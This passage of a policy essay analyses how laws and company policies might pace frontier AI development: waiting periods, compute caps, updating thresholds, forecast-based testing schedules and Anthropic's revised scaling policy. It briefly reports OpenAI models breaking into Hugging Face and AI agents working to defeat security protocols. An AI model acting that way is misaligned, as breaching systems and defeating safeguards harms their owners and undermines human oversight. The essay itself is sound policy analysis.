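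Delay can be very harmful in an emergency. If the damage doubles every day, a shutdown on the tenth day comes after 32 times as much damage as one on the fifth. If progress is smooth and nobody uses the power to order a shutdown, maintaining that power takes little beyond the drills that keep shutdown procedures working. A mistaken order would be far more disruptive, because hospitals and businesses could suddenly lose a system they depend on.

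### How a pace limit slows an abrupt change

An ability can be abrupt in scale without being abrupt in time. On the steep curve in the last section, a fourfold rise in effective compute takes a model from solving 0.2% of the dangerous tasks to solving 50%. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a rise by a factor f takes

log f / log g years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise | Growth between two models six months apart |
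|---|---|---|
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 3-fold | 15 months | 1.7-fold |

A limit that cut growth from ninefold to threefold would double the time between the first faint signs of the ability and the point where it becomes dangerous. That would give developers longer to build safeguards and defenders longer to fix the software flaws that models were beginning to find. Each new model would also be a smaller step beyond the last.

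If an ability is absent at one scale and complete at a slightly larger one, a pace limit can delay the jump but can't make it gradual. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

Limits on training compute may also fail when the gains come from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If a law froze training compute, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year. If AI then doubled the pace at which algorithms improved, growth would return to ninefold. A single discovery that made training ten times as efficient would add roughly a year's normal growth at once.

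Larsen and Dean argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a proposal slows development only if it reduces an input or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. The inputs include compute for training, compute for experiments, and the work of people and AI systems. Limiting experiments slows the search for better methods, since researchers usually have to test their ideas. But a company can still read about a discovery in a rival's paper, and some discoveries may need very few experiments.

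### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes instead to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to help improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

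During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so a 60-day wait doesn't cost 60 days of progress. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, and the next model needs a fixed amount of research. A wait of W days then delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 60-day wait |
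|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days |
| 2 times | 30 days |
| 5 times | 48 days |

In this simplified case, the wait has little downside when models improve gradually and a much larger effect when one improves suddenly. That should appeal to a regulator who can't tell which kind of progress to expect.

But the wait applies only to AI research. A model with an unexpected talent for hacking could go on sale the day its training ended, unless another rule prevented it. The word "significantly" also means that somebody has to notice when a model is much better than the last one. A legislature could remove that requirement by applying the wait to every new frontier model. Under the formula, the wait would probably last only a few days per model if progress turned out smooth.

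In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a much longer version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Because this rule depends on a model's age, applying it doesn't require judging the model's abilities.

### Limits on research compute and on growth

The AI Futures Project's compute-reallocation plan would limit the compute a company uses to make models more capable. The company would log everything its chips do and classify each job by whether it serves that purpose. It would then publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the plan's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to about 19%, raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to about 51%,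 and does more safety research.

A company might try to cheat by renting computers elsewhere or labeling capabilities research as something else. In the longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that its basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rule.

A cap set as a share of compute also allows more research compute as the total grows. Larsen and Dean's main estimate uses a cap of 15%, which cuts research compute from today's 64% by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute triples each year, research compute will be back at today's level after about 16 months, even under the cap. A regulator that wanted the slowdown to last would have to keep lowering the cap.

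The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set such limits. The center could require companies to adopt and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. Only the limits on inputs would protect against an ability that nobody tests for, because the center can't limit the growth of something it doesn't measure. The center could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They call the timing the bill's biggest problem, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

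California's report recommends letting the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If the cap covered only fully automated work, a company could avoid it by keeping one engineer in the process and changing little else. Amodei argues that self-improvement is a spectrum, from writing routine code to building a successor unaided, and that the law needs a principled cutoff.

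A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked companies not to wait for legislation, which it said AI progress would probably outrun. It urged them to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

### How much time would these limits buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures with its own model of AI progress.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
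|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year before AI progress starts to run away |

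The six-week delay resembles a step that Anthropic itself has taken, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November. The delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. The estimates for waits assume that companies apply them to every small improvement from January 2027, so Amodei's version, which covers only significant advances, might gain less time.

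Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two". An error in the model would affect both sets of estimates, so their result is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high.

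Critics who think the danger is close find these delays far too short. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85 when the driver should stop. Larsen and Dean expect even the year their own plan provides to be "most likely insufficient" and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the group's preferred outcome, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public.

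Extra time matters less to someone who expects smooth progress and good warnings. They will mainly want to know what would be lost by delaying.

### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Slower AI progress could mean slower medical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Suppose AI will lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A 60-day delay would then mean about 16,000 more deaths. If going ahead without the delay carries some chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Someone who thinks the extra time would not lower the chance at all should oppose the delay, however large the possible disaster.

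Supporters reply that a limit on building new models need not restrict the use of existing ones. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute for serving customers more than doubles, so people could benefit more from today's models while they wait for better ones. This answers only part of the objection, because some discoveries may need abilities that today's models don't have.

Rivals abroad could also catch up while US companies wait. Amodei cites this risk as a reason to oppose a pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues answer that pacing in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. But Chinese companies could slow down less than US companies. If US companies lost six months and Chinese companies lost three, the American lead would shrink by three months.

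Amodei would combine pacing with chip export controls and talks with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, and no test of today's models can settle that.

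### Entrenchment of large firms

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Big companies can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than small ones. A cap on research compute could hurt small companies even more. A new company with few customers uses almost all its computers for research, so a 15% cap would make starting an AI company nearly impossible. The leaked Anthropic draft also supports the suspicion, since it would have overridden some state laws and let AI companies pay their own evaluators, although the payment could not depend on the results.

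However, a wait that covers only the most capable models burdens the leading developers and lets competitors catch up. Safety advocates also attacked the Anthropic draft as too weak, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would usually favor strict rules that only it could afford to follow. A legislature can reduce the risk of entrenchment by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties, though a jump at an exempt company would then meet fewer safeguards. The fact that a company profits from a rule also doesn't show whether the rule works.

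### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies of it on their own computers. A shutdown order can stop the developer from distributing the model but can't shut down those copies. The developer also can no longer release the model in stages, and nobody can enforce a waiting period on an anonymous user.

Protections therefore have to come before a model's weights are published. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, while it can still switch the model off. If progress is smooth, this only delays the benefits of open access, including outside research that needs the weights. Developers abroad could ignore a rule requiring this delay, but closed models may still give some warning. If open models reach a given ability six months after closed ones, an incident with a closed model gives software companies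 up to six months to fix the flaws it exposed. The extra time helps much less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine or treatment can take far longer to develop than a software fix.

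## How should rules change as evidence arrives?

Lawmakers and companies wrote today's rules while researchers still disagreed about how abilities grow, so some of the assumptions in those rules will turn out to be wrong. A rule made during this dispute should specify what evidence would change it and who can change it. Changes also have to come quickly, because the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles about every 3.6 months.

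### How fast the law can move

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. According to its *Article 51* page, the Commission must do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

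According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. It then adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. Either can also take away the Commission's power to make such changes.

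The Commission has no deadline for beginning a review of the threshold. An internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in late July.

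By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote. A change recommended in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

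An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The legal publication Lawfare describes the yearly review as a feedback loop that lets the rules "adapt promptly", but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability". ARI is right that the law is slow to update, though the Attorney General's power would have made it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law would apply to them.

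The table compares these procedures with the growth in time horizons at METR's latest rate. It includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of AI Act amendments that went through the full legislative process. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and it took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Procedure | Time from proposal to effect | Growth in time horizons over that time |
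|---|---|---|
| EU threshold change, no extension | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| EU threshold change, with extension | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| EU legislation (Digital Omnibus) | About 8 months | Nearly 5-fold |
| California recommendation, then an ordinary bill | 12 months | 10-fold |

These times leave out the work of gathering evidence and drafting a proposal, which California's response to recent incidents includes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in late July 2026. On September 18, Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. The recommendations he ordered came out two months later. If the legislature passes them as an ordinary bill in 2027, they will take effect about 17 months after the break-in. Time horizons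 would grow about 26-fold over those 17 months.

A compute threshold goes out of date more slowly than testing schedules and safety margins, because it depends on how fast training methods improve. If those methods halve the compute an ability needs every nine months, the threshold will be 2.5 times too high after a year. Nobody knew the right threshold that precisely, so a yearly review is tolerable. A yearly review is too slow for testing schedules and safety margins, which depend directly on how fast abilities grow. A legislature can therefore write the threshold into the law and leave the schedule to a regulator or a formula.

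The California review also covers only the three definitions of models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition's harm requirements probably kept the Hugging Face break-in outside the law, and improving the compute threshold each year would not fix that problem.

### What developers could disclose

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report. California relies on companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues warn that the state's early choices, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, will shape its approach for years. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right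 starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53 requires little that would help settle whether AI abilities appear abruptly or smoothly. For each new frontier model, a developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require compute totals, scores from different stages of training, or forecasts. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold. Reason Foundation worries that the reports could become a formality.

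Four further disclosures would be more useful to someone trying to find out how abilities grow.

Compute totals would show how much ability developers get from a given amount of training. Until McCandlish's statement in December, for example, outsiders could not tell that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold. Separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning would also show which stage is producing the gains.

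Scores from copies of a model saved during training would show whether a dangerous ability rose gradually or appeared between one copy and the next. That would help a regulator decide how early in training a developer needs strong security. The scores would be weaker evidence about the next, larger model.

If a developer gave the same cyber test to five models of increasing size, a regulator could estimate how steeply the score rises and set the safety margin accordingly. The developer should share the models' answers as well as their scores, so that other researchers can rescore the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues needed the models' outputs to show that some jumps in arithmetic performance came from the scoring method.

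Forecasts made before training would test whether anyone can predict dangerous abilities. Developers would have to file them in advance, because otherwise they could publish only the successes. EU regulators could start by recording the errors in the estimates that the Code of Practice already asks companies to make.

Some of this information is sensitive, because compute figures can help competitors and detailed scores on biological tasks might help someone choose a model for an attack. SB 53 offers a partial solution. Large developers send confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and from 2027 that office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents without naming the companies. The office could also collect forecasts in confidence and publish only their errors, again without names. But there are so few leading developers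 that readers might still guess whose forecast had failed.

### A sample clause

A rule can use these forecast errors to adjust its own testing schedule, with no new vote or regulation. A clause might read:

1. Before training a covered model, the developer gives the regulator an upper limit for each dangerous ability on the regulator's list. This is a test score that the developer believes the finished model has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
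2. If an upper limit reaches the capability threshold, the developer must have safeguards ready before anyone uses the model.
3. The developer normally runs full tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every six months, whichever comes first.
4. If three or more of its last 20 results exceeded their upper limits, it must test after every twofold rise or every three months. A single result that crosses a capability threshold the developer had expected to stay below has the same effect immediately.
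5. If no more than one of its last 20 qualifying results exceeded its upper limit, and rule 4 does not apply, the developer may wait for an eightfold rise or nine months. A result qualifies only if the previous model scored at least 5% on the same test and the upper limit was below the capability threshold.
6. The developer must always test a new model before anyone uses it. A missing forecast counts as a result above the limit.

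The second rule discourages developers from setting upper limits so high that no score could exceed them. Suppose a score of 50% is dangerous and a developer expects its next model to score 20%. If the developer sets its upper limit at 30%, it needs no new safeguards, but a score of 45% will count against it. If it sets the limit at 60%, the model will probably never exceed it, but the developer has to pay for safeguards now.

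The fifth rule's requirement of a 5% score matters most if abilities appear abruptly. If model after model scores zero, a developer that keeps predicting zero will have a perfect record until the ability appears. Those forecasts are no evidence that the developer can predict a jump, so it shouldn't get a looser schedule for them.

The table shows how well 20 results distinguish a careful forecaster, whose limits fail 5% of the time as intended, from an overconfident one whose limits fail 20% of the time. It leaves out the effect of a single serious surprise.

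| Outcome after 20 results | Careful forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter schedule | 8% | 79% |
| No change | 19% | 14% |
| Looser schedule | 74% | 7% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at hacking may also be unexpectedly good at biology, so 20 results from five models provide less evidence than 20 from 20 different models. A developer might also need more than a year to build a record, which is why one serious surprise tightens the schedule at once. The regulator has to set the test, the token budget and the number of attempts before training begins, or a developer could meet its forecast by testing the model badly.

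A developer that adopts the looser schedule would also have to lower its alert threshold, because doubling the permitted rise in compute between tests doubles the safety margin it needs.

### When a company rewrites its own promises

A formula can't anticipate every reason for changing a rule, so somebody will need discretion. But it is hard to judge whether a developer has used that discretion well. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and turned some of its other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

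Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Williams and Freund report that it argued that risk depends on every leading developer, and that if it alone slowed down, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds hard to apply. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that defining precise thresholds years in advance was extremely hard.

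Difficulty in defining thresholds is good evidence for changing a rule, because it shows that the rule doesn't measure what its writers intended. The collective action argument shows that one company's restraint may achieve little, which is a better argument for a law that binds every company than for weaker promises. It doesn't show that the old safeguards were unnecessary, because a model is just as dangerous whether or not a rival has built a similar one.

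Williams and Freund, of GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency". The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise to pause and using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was untrue. They thought it better to admit the constraint, and noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards.

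But they worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they thought Anthropic could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum level of safety staffing. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, given its own reasoning. It has since done more of that, through the legislative framework it published in June and Amodei's essays in the autumn.

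The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, but objects that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier online discussion, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger called the conditions for a pause "very clear", and Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression and that breaking the promise makes future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He now treats the policy as a statement of intentions.

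Thomas accepts part of this criticism. He says that much of the original policy, and many employees' statements about it, made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and that this reflected poor judgment. But he also thinks the experiment partly succeeded, because a company could test precise thresholds and abandon them when they worked badly, whereas a law containing them might have been much harder to change.

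The value of the old promise depends on how abilities grow. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. This is a particular problem if progress is smooth, because each model is only a little more dangerous than the last and a company can always find a reason to release one more. A fixed threshold provides a definite point at which to decide, which smooth progress does not. If an ability arrives abruptly, people are more likely to notice the change, though perhaps too late.

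A developer that is still learning can't sensibly promise never to change its policy, but it can promise to follow a procedure for changing it. Thomas recalls that in January 2025, more than a year before the new policy's release, Anthropic staff had wide access to early discussion of something like it. A 90-day public notice period would have given outsiders time to object.

SB 53 does not require a large developer to give notice before changing its framework. If the change is important, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first. Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, so a change to its better-known policy may not trigger even the publication requirement.

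### Who should decide that the evidence has changed?

The developer knows the most about its models and can act fastest, but it also gains the most from deciding that a safeguard is no longer necessary. This conflict of interest matters less when the developer is tightening its rules, so a law could let it do that on its own but require outside approval to loosen them.

An outside auditor has less to gain from a release, but the profession barely exists. According to Moses, California's new SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria for approving them due by May 2027, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Legislators had already removed from SB 53 a requirement for audits starting in 2030. The Governor of California reports that Newsom has since ordered state agencies to speed up SB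 813 and AB 1405. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One obvious pitfall is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may worry about losing its client.

Governments can demand information and impose a decision on every company at once. California's November recommendations would give the state more of this power. The difficulty is having the capacity to use it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. The Commission has nonetheless begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

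Companies and governments also recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives companies' safety reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find a judge with no ties to the industry.

Dividing the work reduces these problems. The developer can make the forecasts, an auditor can run the tests and record the errors, and routine adjustments can follow a formula like the sample clause. The state would need to judge only unusual cases, such as a request to drop a safeguard, and would publish its reasons. The developer could pay for the audit through a fee to the state, which would choose the auditor.

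The law also has to specify which rule applies while the state is deciding. If a developer asks for weaker safeguards, the existing ones should stay until the state agrees. If new evidence suggests a danger, the regulator could tighten the rules at once for six months. The stricter rules would then expire unless the regulator showed they were still needed, so a false alarm would not lead to permanent restrictions.
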